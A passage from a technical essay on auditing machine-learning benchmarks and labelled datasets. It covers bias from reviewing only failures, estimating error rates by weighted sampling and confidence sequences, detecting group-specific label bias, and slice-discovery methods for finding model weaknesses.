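The last term is the error, which is larger for weaker models because they get more undeserved passes. A model that can solve only 40% of the sound tasks scores 42% on the original benchmark and 46.7% after the clean-up. The original score was nearly right because the two kinds of fault almost cancelled out, and reviewing the failures made it less accurate. The clean-up also understates the difference between the two models, giving 35.6 points instead of 40.

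Real tests are seldom so completely faulty. A narrow test still accepts some correct solutions, and a weak test still rejects some wrong ones. But if reviewers can only excuse failures, their review can only raise scores, so a higher score after such an audit is not in itself evidence of greater accuracy.

### The same mistake in medical testing

Medical statisticians call this procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one and run a third test only on the people for whom the two disagree. In its 2007 guidance on reporting studies of diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration advised against using the result to estimate a test's accuracy.

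The guidance gives an example with 220 people. The new and old tests agree for 211 of them, or 95.9%. A definitive third test on the other nine shows that the new test was right for eight. If the researchers correct the old test's results to match, agreement rises to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. But nobody rechecked the 211 people on whom the tests agreed, and both tests were wrong for seven of them. The new test was therefore right for 212 people, or 96.4%. It found 44 of the 51 people who had the condition (86.3%), whereas in the corrected table it appears to have found 45 of 46 (97.8%).

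In a benchmark audit, the model's answer corresponds to the new test, the answer key to the old test, and the expert to the third test. The FDA notes that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement, because cases can move from disagreement to agreement but never back. In the same way, a model's score would rise if reviewers excused its failures at random. The FDA's condition for an unbiased estimate also applies to benchmarks, so someone with a reliable way of finding the truth has to check at least some of the items where the model and the answer key agree.

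Other medical sources give the same advice. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review, says discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) treats it as an example of verification bias and calls for adjustment. This bias arises when researchers know the truth for only some cases.

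Researchers can still report what they learned from the disagreements. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026), a third test agreed with the new test in 55 of 86 disagreements and with the established test in 31. The researchers published those counts but did not change any result in the main comparison. A benchmark audit could similarly report how many failures came from errors in the benchmark, without using that number to correct the score.

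### Audits of answers that passed

Few audits have looked for false passes, partly because nobody has a reason to complain about a pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for them in SWE-bench Verified by writing stronger tests. Their program first finds code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run, and a language model writes tests for that code. Another language model then writes deliberately wrong solutions that pass the old tests, and the program adds tests to catch them.

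The researchers collected 11,041 passing solutions from the 30 highest-ranked coding systems. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

An earlier attempt, *UTBoost* (2025), found far fewer false passes. It identified 169 wrong solutions that SWE-bench Verified had counted as passes, and correcting those results changed 24.4% of the places in the ranking. When Yu and colleagues applied UTBoost's tests to the top system, its score fell by only one point.

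Stricter tests can also create false failures, the fault that OpenAI found most often. For example, one request was to change how a program passes a database password to another program. The old tests used only passwords stored as text. A new test also uses passwords stored as numbers, and it caught 25 solutions. Those solutions would crash on such a password, but if the request doesn't mention passwords stored as numbers, OpenAI's reviewers might have called the test too wide. Yu and colleagues try to avoid this problem by having language models loosen tests that fit only the original fix, and by checking that the original fix still passes. Other correct solutions could still fail, so engineers should read a sample of the rejected ones.

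These results show that an audit of failures can leave a system's score very uncertain. The top system passed 394 of the 500 tasks. If it failed all 82 tasks that OpenAI found faulty, removing them would raise its score to 394/418, or 94%. Counting only the solutions that also pass UTBoost's tests lowers this to 93%, and counting only those that also pass Yu and colleagues' tests lowers it to 74%. The calculation is rough, because the system may have passed some of the 82. Still, the choice of tests for false passes changes the score by almost 19 points, which is more uncertainty than OpenAI's audit could have removed.

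Reviewers can also screen passing solutions to choose which to read. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) traced 36.4% of the certainly wrong solutions to faulty extra changes in the program's behaviour. Solutions that make extra changes are therefore a good place to start, although most of the errors had other causes.

The audits differ in how far they could have found false passes:

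| Audit | What it reviewed | Could it find false passes? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen by o3's failures | Only signs of memorised solutions |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, chosen by a filter | Yes, within the flagged tasks |
| Ansari and colleagues, four sets | 250 of 502 questions, all failed | No |
| Ansari and colleagues, CMT-Benchmark and CritPt | All 50 questions and 56 of 70 | Yes, because experts checked the answers to every selected question |
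| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 solutions that had passed | Yes, using new tests instead of experts |

### Estimating faults from a partial review

An auditor who can't review everything can still get an unbiased estimate of the error rate by also reviewing a random sample of the items the screen didn't flag. In *SynthAVE*, the dataset of product descriptions with machine-made labels, a panel of language models disagreed with 11.1% of the labels, and experts who reviewed all of those found that 66.8% were wrong. If the other 88.9% were all correct, which a random sample could check, 7.4% of the dataset would be mislabelled.

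To test that assumption, an expert checked 400 labels that the panel had accepted. In 100 of these cases the panel had been unanimous, and the expert found no errors. In the other 300, some panel members had dissented, and the expert rejected 12 labels, or 4%. Unanimous cases make up 40.8% of the accepted labels and the others 59.2%, so the error rate among accepted labels is

0.408 × 0% + 0.592 × 4% = 2.37%

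and the error rate for the whole dataset is

0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 66.8% = 9.5%

The accepted labels therefore contain about 270 errors, in addition to the 946 that experts found among the disputed ones, so the panel's recall is about 78%. This estimate is uncertain, because finding no errors in 100 unanimous cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3% in such cases. If it were 3%, the error rate for the whole dataset would be 10.6%.

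The same calculation can be done item by item, with each reviewed item counted as the number of items it represents. Experts checked every disputed label, so each error there counts once. They checked 300 of the about 6,700 accepted labels that had some dissent, so each of the 12 errors they found there counts about 22.3 times, which gives the 270 hidden errors. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, because each item's weight is 1 divided by its chance of selection.

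Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, tested the method in a simulation of 10,000 cases. Cases closer to the model's dividing line between yes and no were more likely to be sampled. The model detected 75% of all positive cases but only 63% of those in the sample, because the sample contained too many hard ones. Weighting each case by the inverse of its chance of selection brought the estimate back to 75%. The weighted estimate varied more from run to run, between 72% and 79%, because a few easy cases represented many others.

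Weighting works only if every item has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Reviewing only the items that models fail gives the other items no chance, and weighting can't correct for that. Corbin and colleagues faced the same problem with a proposed system that tells doctors when a blood test is unnecessary, because nobody learns the result of a test that the doctor doesn't order. They propose withholding the advice at random in a small share of cases. An auditor can do something similar by sending a few unflagged items to the experts each week.

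*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which Pinterest uses to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of entering the daily sample rises with the number of people who saw it and the risk score a model gives it. A small constant in the formula gives even the safest-looking items some chance. The company then divides each sampled item's contribution to the estimate by that item's chance of selection. If the risk model gets worse, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

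### Where to spend the reviews

For the most precise estimate, an auditor should choose the number of random reviews in each group in proportion to

number of items in the group × √(e(1 − e))

where e is the group's error rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a result that is either right or wrong, so it is largest when half of the labels are wrong. In SynthAVE, it is 0.15 for accepted labels and 0.47 for disputed ones. But there are eight times as many accepted labels, so they should get about 72% of the reviews. An auditor who divided the reviews this way would need about 340 to estimate the overall error rate to within two percentage points, compared with about 830 for a simple random sample.

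This division is best for measuring how many labels are wrong. A maintainer who wants to correct as many labels as possible should read the disputed ones first, as SynthAVE's experts did. A maintainer can do both within one budget by reserving part of it for the random sample.

The error rates are unknown at the start, so auditors must guess them or run a pilot. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes software that uses a pilot to choose which records to review next. In a pilot on 350 LinkedIn records labelled by the language model Qwen, reviewers found 62 records that Qwen had missed and 8 that it had wrongly flagged. The misses caused an estimated 91% of the bias in the study's final result, so the software assigned the next reviews to unflagged records. When the researchers added a rule about location to the labelling, the misses caused only about half of the bias, and the software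 split the reviews between flagged and unflagged records.

A small pilot can give a misleading estimate of how much of the bias the misses cause. In a test with artificial data, the misses caused 12% of the bias, but the estimate was 45% after 400 reviews and still 21% after 1,500.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

An auditor can also use a confidence sequence to update the estimates after every review and stop once they are precise enough. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each review, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the guarantee holds whenever the auditor stops. Ordinary confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance. If the auditor recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after each review and uses the results to decide when to stop, the final interval will miss the true value more than 5% of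 the time.

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, combine confidence sequences with an adaptive choice of what to review. Their method, ATLAS, divides the dataset into groups by recorded label and, where useful, by source, such as the camera that took a picture. It predicts each group's error rate from the reviews so far and favours large groups with uncertain labels. Each group keeps some chance of selection. When an expert has checked an item, the method calculates

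new estimate = predicted overall rate + [M / (N × π)] × (result − predicted rate for the group)

The result is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. M is the number of unreviewed items in the group, N is the size of the dataset, and π is the chance of choosing that group. A single estimate of this kind is very noisy, though better predictions reduce the noise, and it is right on average even if the predictions are poor.

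The method turns these estimates into intervals by placing imaginary bets against every possible error rate. For each candidate rate, one gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the true rate is higher, while another starts with the same stake and bets that it is lower. If the candidate is the true rate, the bets are fair, and each gambler has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The 95% interval contains every candidate rate for which neither gambler has reached 40.

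Lin and colleagues tested the method on datasets for which they already had correct labels. The table shows the median number of reviews needed to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence. ImageNet here means the re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues, and CleanCoNLL is a corrected set of news texts with labelled names.

| Dataset | ATLAS, adaptive choice | ATLAS, random choice | Earlier confidence sequence, random choice |
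|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | 4,021 |
| CIFAR-10N | 790 | 980 | 4,035 |
| ImageNet | 1,394 | 1,539 | 2,216 |
| CleanCoNLL | 281 | 293 | 435 |

Most of the saving comes from the better intervals. Choosing the items adaptively saves another 26% on the wildlife records but only 4% on CleanCoNLL, so a maintainer without the software to do this would lose fairly little by sampling at random.

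Adaptive choice helps more when some errors matter more than others. The wildlife records feed into a biodiversity score that can determine payments to landowners. Labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species and raises the score, whereas confusing two common animals hardly changes it. The original labels gave a score of 8.16 and the corrected ones 4.94. When Lin and colleagues focused the reviews on this kind of score instead of the error rate, adaptive choice needed 36% to 71% fewer reviews than random choice across five tests. Benchmark maintainers could likewise focus their reviews on the items that decide which of two models ranks higher.

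All of these methods treat the expert's verdict as correct. Reviewers' false alarms matter most where faults are rare, as they may be among passes. Dobi and colleagues give the example of a fault that affects 0.1% of items. If reviewers also wrongly report it in 0.1% of sound items, about half of their reports are mistaken. A second opinion on every reported false pass would remove many of these mistakes.

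Even 603 reviews are more than the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and each review is expensive because it takes six engineers. A small random sample of the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently would still have helped. If OpenAI's engineers had also read 50 of those tasks, together with the solutions that passed, and had found faults in five, they could have said with 95% confidence that between about 12 and 79 of the 362 were faulty.

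## Finding bias when group labels are missing

An auditor needs group labels to compare a model's error rates by sex, age or skin tone, but many datasets lack them. Hooker and colleagues proposed in a 2020 study of blond-hair classification that an expert could instead look at who appears among hard-to-classify examples chosen without those labels.

Even with group labels, comparing error rates across groups can mislead, because those rates are measured against the recorded answers. If the answers are wrong more often for one group, the comparison can make a fair model look biased or hide a real bias.

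### Disagreement between full and compressed networks

Hooker and colleagues look for examples on which full and compressed networks disagree, which they call Compression Identified Exemplars (CIEs). CIEs extend the 2019 study's PIEs from pruning to quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. They reason that a compressed network keeps its overall accuracy by losing features that are rare in the training data, so the examples it classifies differently should include many rare ones.

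As for PIEs, an engineer trains 30 full networks and 30 compressed ones. For each photograph, a program counts the votes in both sets of networks and calculates the taxicab distance between them:

d = Σᵢ | bᵢ − vᵢ |

Here bᵢ is the number of full networks that predict class i, and vᵢ is the number of compressed networks that predict it. Suppose 28 full networks predict "blond" and 2 predict "not blond", while 10 compressed networks predict "blond" and 20 predict "not blond". The distance is |28 − 10| + |2 − 20| = 36, out of a maximum of 60. The expert then reviews as many of the photographs with the largest distances as time allows.

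The older rule, which flags a photograph if the majority changes, can flag trivial differences and miss large ones. It flags a shift from 16 "blond" votes to 14, where the taxicab distance is only 4, but not a shift from 30 votes to 16, where the distance is 28. Hooker and colleagues proved that another common measure, the Jaccard distance, ranks photographs in the same order as the taxicab distance.

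Both rules need networks that sometimes disagree, so they find nothing in a training set that all the networks have memorised perfectly.

### The results on CelebA

Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "male" and "young". Removing 95% of the model's weights lowered accuracy only slightly, from 94.73% to 93.39%. To see which groups had the extra errors, the researchers used group labels that a real auditor might lack.

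In the table, the false positive rate is the share of non-blond people the networks classified as blond, and the miss rate is the share of blond people they classified as not blond.

| Measure | Group | Full networks | 95% pruned | Rise in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 0.46 | 49.54% |
| False positive rate | Women | 4.12% | 4.39% | 0.27 | 6.32% |
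| Miss rate | Men | 62.65% | 67.92% | 5.27 | 8.41% |
| Miss rate | Women | 19.09% | 26.78% | 7.69 | 40.30% |
| False positive rate | Younger people | 2.59% | 2.67% | 0.08 | 3.35% |
| False positive rate | Older people | 3.18% | 4.32% | 1.14 | 36.02% |
| Miss rate | Younger people | 21.35% | 28.57% | 7.22 | 33.83% |
| Miss rate | Older people | 24.47% | 33.13% | 8.66 | 35.39% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first two rows and link the difference to the rarity of blond men in the training data. The 49.54% rise is from a low starting rate, so it amounts to only about five more mistakes per 1,000 men without blond hair, compared with about three more per 1,000 women without blond hair.

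The explanation also fits the results poorly. False positives among men come only from those without blond hair, who the reported rates imply were about 98% of the men tested. If pruning had made the networks rely more on the rule that men are not blond, they would have wrongly called fewer men blond, but they called more. The few blond men affect the miss rate, and the gap in that rate between men and women narrowed slightly, from 43.6 to 41.1 percentage points. Overall error rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

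The evidence on age is more consistent. Both rates rose more for older people than for younger ones, in percentage points and in relative terms. For older men, the false positive rate doubled from 1.12% to 2.25%. An auditor who looked only at sex would reach different conclusions depending on the measure.

The researchers then plotted each attribute's frequency in the training data against its frequency among the CIEs. Rare attributes were over-represented among the CIEs, as the method requires.

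### What the flagged photographs can reveal

The networks classified only about half of the photographs with a changed majority correctly, and Hooker and colleagues present this as evidence that CIEs are hard. But with two classes, the rule for selecting CIEs largely produces this result. When the full and compressed networks' majority predictions differ, exactly one matches the recorded label, so the two majorities' accuracies on these photographs add up to 100%, whatever the photographs show. Individual networks' predictions sometimes differ from their majority's, so their average accuracy is only approximately 50%.

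The taxicab ranking provides better evidence, because an auditor can choose how many photographs to take from the top. The networks with 95% of their weights removed classified 60.5% of the highest-scoring tenth correctly, so this tenth contained about 60% of their errors. The ranking is a reasonable way to find errors, though Hooker and colleagues did not compare it with scores that take less computation.

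The ranking can miss a bias that full and compressed networks share, such as their failure on most blond men. If all 60 networks classify a blond man as "not blond", the distance is zero and the expert never sees the photograph. The CIE method is designed to find what compression changes, so an auditor of the original model needs a score that also detects errors that remain after compression.

Hooker and colleagues did not test whether experts could discover an unknown bias from CIEs. They used CelebA's attribute labels to count how often each attribute occurred. Without the labels, an expert would have to notice the pattern and know how common the group is in the whole dataset. Forty older faces in a batch of 100 CIEs would not suggest bias if 40% of all the faces are older. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021), which proposes other measures of bias in compressed models, adds that not every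 CIE is a problem.

### A reanalysis with better pruning

Much of the damage in the 2020 study may have come from how the networks were pruned and trained. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) returned to CelebA, trained networks for longer, and pruned them by comparing weights across the whole network instead of within each layer. Networks that predicted all 40 attributes together averaged 90.4% accuracy before pruning and 91.5% with 99% of their weights removed.

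They measured bias amplification, which is how far a network exaggerates an existing link between a group and an attribute:

bias amplification = group's share of predicted positives − group's share of labelled positives

If women make up 80% of the people labelled as having wavy hair and 85% of those the network predicts have it, bias amplification is 0.05. In the networks that predicted all 40 attributes, bias amplification barely increased until 90% to 95% of the weights were removed, then rose more clearly.

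In networks trained on one attribute at a time, as in the 2020 study, pruning hardly changed bias amplification. But even before pruning, it was much higher than in networks trained on all the attributes together. For the attribute "oval face" and the group "male", it was about 0.15, compared with 0.04. Comparing full and compressed versions of a single-attribute network would therefore reveal little of its bias.

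Iofinova and colleagues also found a way to choose photographs that takes less computation. Most CIEs were photographs for which the full network's prediction was already uncertain, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 for the attribute. An auditor can calculate this uncertainty from one network, whereas finding CIEs requires many networks and has to be repeated for each level of pruning. When the researchers replaced the most uncertain 5% of predictions with the recorded labels, average bias amplification in the most heavily pruned networks fell by 23%, and replacing 10% lowered it by 35%.

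That test simulated human review by treating the recorded labels as correct. It also replaced predictions only for attributes where the full network already amplified bias, and finding those attributes requires group labels.

For other kinds of model, *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes the effect of compression on bias as an open question, with results that vary by method, field and group. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of 50 quantised language models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased, while overall bias scores changed by less than 2%. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones. An auditor who compares individual answers would therefore notice changes that averages can hide.

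### Labels that are wrong for one group

Iofinova and colleagues looked at CelebA's photographs and found that some attributes were hard for people to judge too. For example, it was difficult to tell whether someone was wearing lipstick without clues such as the person's gender or other make-up. An annotator who uses those clues will make different mistakes for men and women, and so may an expert who checks the labels later.

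Label bias can arise before anyone annotates anything. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2025), in *Bias-Aware Mislabeling Detection via Decoupled Confident Learning*, review research on three sources:

- **People's judgements.** Annotators were more likely to mislabel hate speech as harmless when it targeted LGBTQ people.
- **Measuring instruments.** Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, tend to read too high on darker skin. They missed low oxygen levels in Black patients at nearly three times the rate for white patients.
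- **Substitute measures.** Some American health systems used the cost of past care to estimate how much care patients needed. Black patients had often incurred lower costs than white patients with comparable conditions, so the systems underestimated their needs.

To correct the last two, reviewers need a different kind of evidence, such as a blood test or a direct assessment of health. Reading the records more carefully will not help, because a doctor would see the same oxygen reading and an accountant would confirm that the cost is accurate.

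### How wrong labels distort measured gaps

Suppose a model screens two groups for a disease, and each group contains 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy people. In group A, the records are correct, and the model misses 10% of ill people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. In group B, the records list 200 of the ill people as healthy. The table shows what an auditor who trusts those records would measure for group B in two cases, one where the wrong records did not affect the model's predictions and one where the model learned to repeat them.

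| Model's behaviour in group B | Real miss rate | Measured miss rate | Real false positive rate | Measured false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffected by the wrong records | 10% | 10% | 5% | 19.2% |
| Repeats the wrong records | 28% | 10% | 5% | 4.2% |

The unaffected model treats both groups equally, but it appears to raise almost four times as many false alarms in group B. This is because it correctly flags 180 of the 200 people whose records are wrong, and the auditor counts each of these flags as a false alarm. The model that repeats the errors in the records misses 28% of the ill people in group B, yet its measured rates there are almost the same as in group A. A developer who chose the model with the smaller measured gap would choose the biased one.

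Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, produced both distortions in one experiment. Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object, here a face. They shrank the outlines in a chosen share of the photographs of women and left the outlines of men unchanged. They then measured how well a network's outlines overlapped the recorded outlines and the originals.

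With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the gap in overlap between men and women was 11.4 points against the recorded outlines and 5.5 points against the originals. With three-quarters shrunk, the gap fell to 10.0 points against the recorded outlines but rose to 17.0 against the originals. When half were shrunk, the network probably still drew most women's faces correctly, which lowered its score against the shrunken outlines. When three-quarters were shrunk, it had learned to draw women's faces too small, which matched the recorded outlines.

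Random label errors can also distort a comparison, especially for small groups. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) measured how randomly flipping up to 30% of test labels changed calibration error, the gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. In every test, calibration error changed by a larger percentage for the smallest group than for the largest. On one income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed calibration error by at least 20%.

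Wrong training labels had a similar effect, and training methods designed to tolerate them mainly helped the larger group. In a test on altered CIFAR-10 images, calibration in the majority group remained stable until more than a quarter of the labels were wrong, but even low error rates affected calibration in the minority group, which made up 30% of the images. Auditors therefore need to check labels in small groups especially carefully, even if nobody suspects prejudice.

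### Running confident learning separately for each group

Standard confident learning assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true class, but label bias violates this assumption. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky therefore run the method separately for each group, an approach they first proposed in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023). Each group gets its own model and thresholds, and the flagging then works much as in the standard method.

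Suppose annotators label 40% of the hateful posts about one group as harmless and make no other mistakes. A good model for that group will give hateful posts a probability of about 0.6, because 60% of them have the label "hateful". The group's threshold for "hateful", which is the average probability among posts with that label, is also about 0.6, so the method can flag the wrong labels. If labels for the other groups are accurate, pooling the data might raise the threshold to 0.9. Hateful posts about the first group would then fall below it, and the method would miss their wrong labels.

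Li and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The proof assumes that fewer than half of the labels are wrong for each true class in each group, and that errors within those classes are random. Errors are not random if annotators always overlook the same coded insult. A model will then learn that posts containing it are harmless, just as models learned the misfiled memos in RVL-CDIP.

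In a simulation, 40% of the minority's positive labels were wrongly recorded as negative. The group-wise method found 80.0% of those errors. Standard confident learning found 14.6%, hardly more than the 13.9% found by random selection. For the majority's main type of error, the group-wise method found 72.5% and the standard one found 66.4%.

The simulation's design strongly favours separate models. Li and colleagues generated data in which the best dividing lines for the two groups were almost at right angles, then used classifiers limited to a single straight line. A more flexible classifier trained on everyone might have fitted both groups, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from separate thresholds.

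A test on real hate-speech data is more informative. Each post had an ordinary label from a direct question about whether it was hate speech, and a more expensive one based on eight aspects, such as whether it humiliated people or incited violence. Li and colleagues treated the second label as correct. The group-wise method found the largest share of wrong labels for every group except men, where it came second. But the two labels may partly reflect different definitions of hate speech, so some of the "errors" could be disagreements about the criteria.

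The method also needs many examples from each group. Li and colleagues left out groups with fewer than 3,000 posts, partly because each group's neural network needed enough training data. The method may therefore not work for the smallest groups, where wrong labels distort comparisons most.

Other methods rank training examples by their influence, an estimate of how much each one changes a model's predictions. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, flipped 20% of the labels in one class of handwritten digits and detected nearly 90% of the flipped labels. The ranking needs no group labels. However, the errors depended on class, not group, so the test does not establish that the method works for label bias. Adebayo and colleagues instead rank training examples by their effect on calibration in a chosen group. This requires group labels for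 the test data, but not for the much larger training set.

### When most of a group's labels are wrong

Parikh and colleagues adapted confident learning to outlines, using one set of thresholds for everyone and then comparing the results by group. For each image, they counted the pixels where the network confidently disagreed with the recorded outline and divided by the area covered by either the recorded outline or the network's. They also noted whether the disputed pixels lay inside or outside the recorded outline, which indicates whether annotators drew it too large or too small.

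The audit worked well for moderate bias. The rate of suspected errors for men stayed around 3%. For women it was 3.1% with no outlines shrunk, 9.3% with a quarter shrunk and 15.0% with half shrunk, and the audit correctly indicated that the outlines were too small. When all the women's outlines were shrunk, both signals weakened, although the real gap in overlap had grown to 21.0 points. The network had learned to predict small outlines for women, so its predictions no longer conflicted with the labels. A low rate of suspected errors therefore does not prove that a group's labels are accurate.

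A high rate of suspected errors can also be misleading. On photographs of skin lesions, the audit's suspected error rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. The labels for darker skin may be worse, or the network may have more trouble finding the edges of lesions on darker skin. Only an independent check of the outlines could distinguish these explanations.

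Parikh and colleagues also trained a network to draw everyone's outlines in the style used for one reference group. When all the women's outlines had been shrunk, this reduced the real gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points. The method requires knowing which group has the better labels. The researchers tried choosing the group the network learned more easily, but they warn that its images may simply be easier and recommend that an expert confirm the choice. If every group's labels are biased, no group can serve as a reference.

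### Who can supply group information

An auditor can find hard examples without group labels, but needs more information about groups to turn a suspicion into a measurement.

| Step | Information about groups | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Choose hard examples | None | |
| Notice a possible pattern | Whatever is visible in the examples | Reviewers, or a slice-discovery program that groups similar failures |
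| Test whether a group is over-represented | Group labels for the flagged examples and a random sample | The people concerned, or annotators |
| Compare error rates | Group labels and reliable answers for a random sample | The people concerned, plus subject experts |
| Run confident learning by group | Group labels for all the examples searched | Existing records, or the people concerned |
| Decide whose labels are more accurate | Group labels and independent evidence | Specialists with access to tests or original records |

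People are usually the best source for their own gender or ethnicity, and participants in the typing study by Hopkins and colleagues reported these themselves. Annotators can only record how someone appears to them. CelebA's "male" and "young" labels are judgements of this kind, and the dataset allows only two values for gender. Such labels may still suit an audit of how a camera system treats people who look older. In the hate-speech data, the relevant group was the one a post attacked, so readers could identify it from the text.

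Li and colleagues list privacy and legal liability among the reasons why datasets with both group labels and reliable answers are rare. An auditor can collect less personal data by gathering group labels only where the question requires them. For example, an auditor needs around 100 blond men to estimate their miss rate to within about ten percentage points. Blond men make up 0.85% of the data, so finding that many would take almost 12,000 random photographs. But the miss rate depends only on people who are blond, so the auditor can search just the photographs labelled "blond", about 1 in 17 of which show men. If the hair labels are accurate, annotators would need to record gender for only about 1,750 of those photographs.

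## From individual failures to tested claims about a model

An auditor can count errors by group only after deciding which group to check. An auditor who starts from individual failures has to find the group first, then show that the model does worse on it.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a company testing a model that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. The auditor collects the signs the model missed, perhaps adding drivers' reports or, for a compressed model, CIEs. Someone checks that the model caused each failure, since a wrong label or a faulty grader can also cause one. The auditor then groups the remaining failures and notices that many of the photographs show snow.

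Suppose snow appears in 40% of the failures. That means little if snow also appears in 38% of the successes, but a lot if it appears in only 5% of them. The table shows both cases for 1,000 photographs, in which the model missed 200 signs and found 800.

| Snow among successes | Missed in snow | Missed without snow |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (304 photographs) | 80 of 384 (20.8%) | 120 of 616 (19.5%) |
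| 5% (40 photographs) | 80 of 120 (66.7%) | 120 of 880 (13.6%) |

In general,

odds of failure with the feature = overall odds of failure × (share of failures with the feature ÷ share of successes with it)

The overall odds of missing a sign are 200 to 800, or 0.25. In the second case the ratio is 40 ÷ 5 = 8, so the odds in snow are 0.25 × 8 = 2, or two missed signs for each one found. A random sample of 100 successes is enough to tell 38% from 5%, so the auditor doesn't have to look at every success.

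Even the second case doesn't show that snow causes the failures. Snowy photographs may also be darker, and the auditor chose to count snow because of these same failures. The next step is to gather new photographs with and without snow that are otherwise as similar as possible, such as pictures of the same junctions at the same hour before and after a snowfall. If the model misses about as many signs either way, the claim was wrong. Finding that out early saves money, because the company might otherwise send cars to collect snowy photographs or delay its launch in cold regions. Johnson and colleagues add that efforts to fix a weakness that doesn't exist may make the model worse for other groups.

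### How programs group failures

Slice discovery methods automate the grouping. They search a dataset for groups of similar examples on which a model does badly, without needing labels for the groups. Most use embeddings, which represent similar pictures or texts as similar lists of numbers.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, take the embedding from the last layer before the model's output. Each example has a position xᵢ in that layer and a loss ℓᵢ, which is larger the worse the prediction. The program chooses a centre μ and gives each example a weight:

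kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the centre and falls to 0 at a distance that depends on τ. The program then adjusts μ and τ to find the region with the highest average loss:

maximise Σᵢ kᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ, subject to Σᵢ kᵢ ≥ S

Without the minimum total weight S, the region could shrink to the single example with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data. To find another group, the program lowers the losses of the examples it has already found and searches again.

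For a model that predicted gender from photographs of faces, the regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed faces, Black people in poor light, and Asian people. For a model that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, one region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently labeled negative.

Ranking the reviews by loss would not have revealed the Spanish ones, because the reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled. One said that even one star was too high for a CD, but its recorded rating was four or five stars. Scattered label errors like this have little in common, so they seldom fill a region. Ranking is therefore suited to finding label errors, and grouping to finding a model's weaknesses. The results were less clear on chest X-rays and on questions about written passages.

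Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use embeddings from a separate model, such as CLIP, that places pictures and text in the same space. Their program assumes that each example belongs to one of several slices. It fits the slices by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(zᵢ | j) × [P(yᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)]^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding, yᵢ the recorded label and ŷᵢ the model's prediction. The label and prediction terms help group examples with the same kind of error, such as missed signs. A larger γ gives more weight to the kind of error and less to how similar the examples look.

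Domino can also describe a slice in words. It averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For a slice of snowy stop signs, the subtraction should remove most of "stop sign" and leave something close to "snow".

### Missed and misleading slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and a slice on which the model was known to do badly. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the first phrase it gave to describe a slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model failed.

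On photographs where a model had relied on a misleading clue, sorting the examples by recorded label and predicted label worked better than Domino's much more complex method. A model that relies on a clue probably makes most of its mistakes where the clue is missing, so its errors already form a fairly uniform group.

A method passed this test if any of its slices matched the known one, so spurious slices didn't count against it. Those matter to auditors too, because each one takes time to investigate. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) built a test that can count spurious slices. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks to detect squares, but mislabeled certain combinations in the training data, such as squares with circles. The networks then failed on nearly all pictures with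 those combinations and were 99% accurate on the rest, so the researchers knew every weakness.

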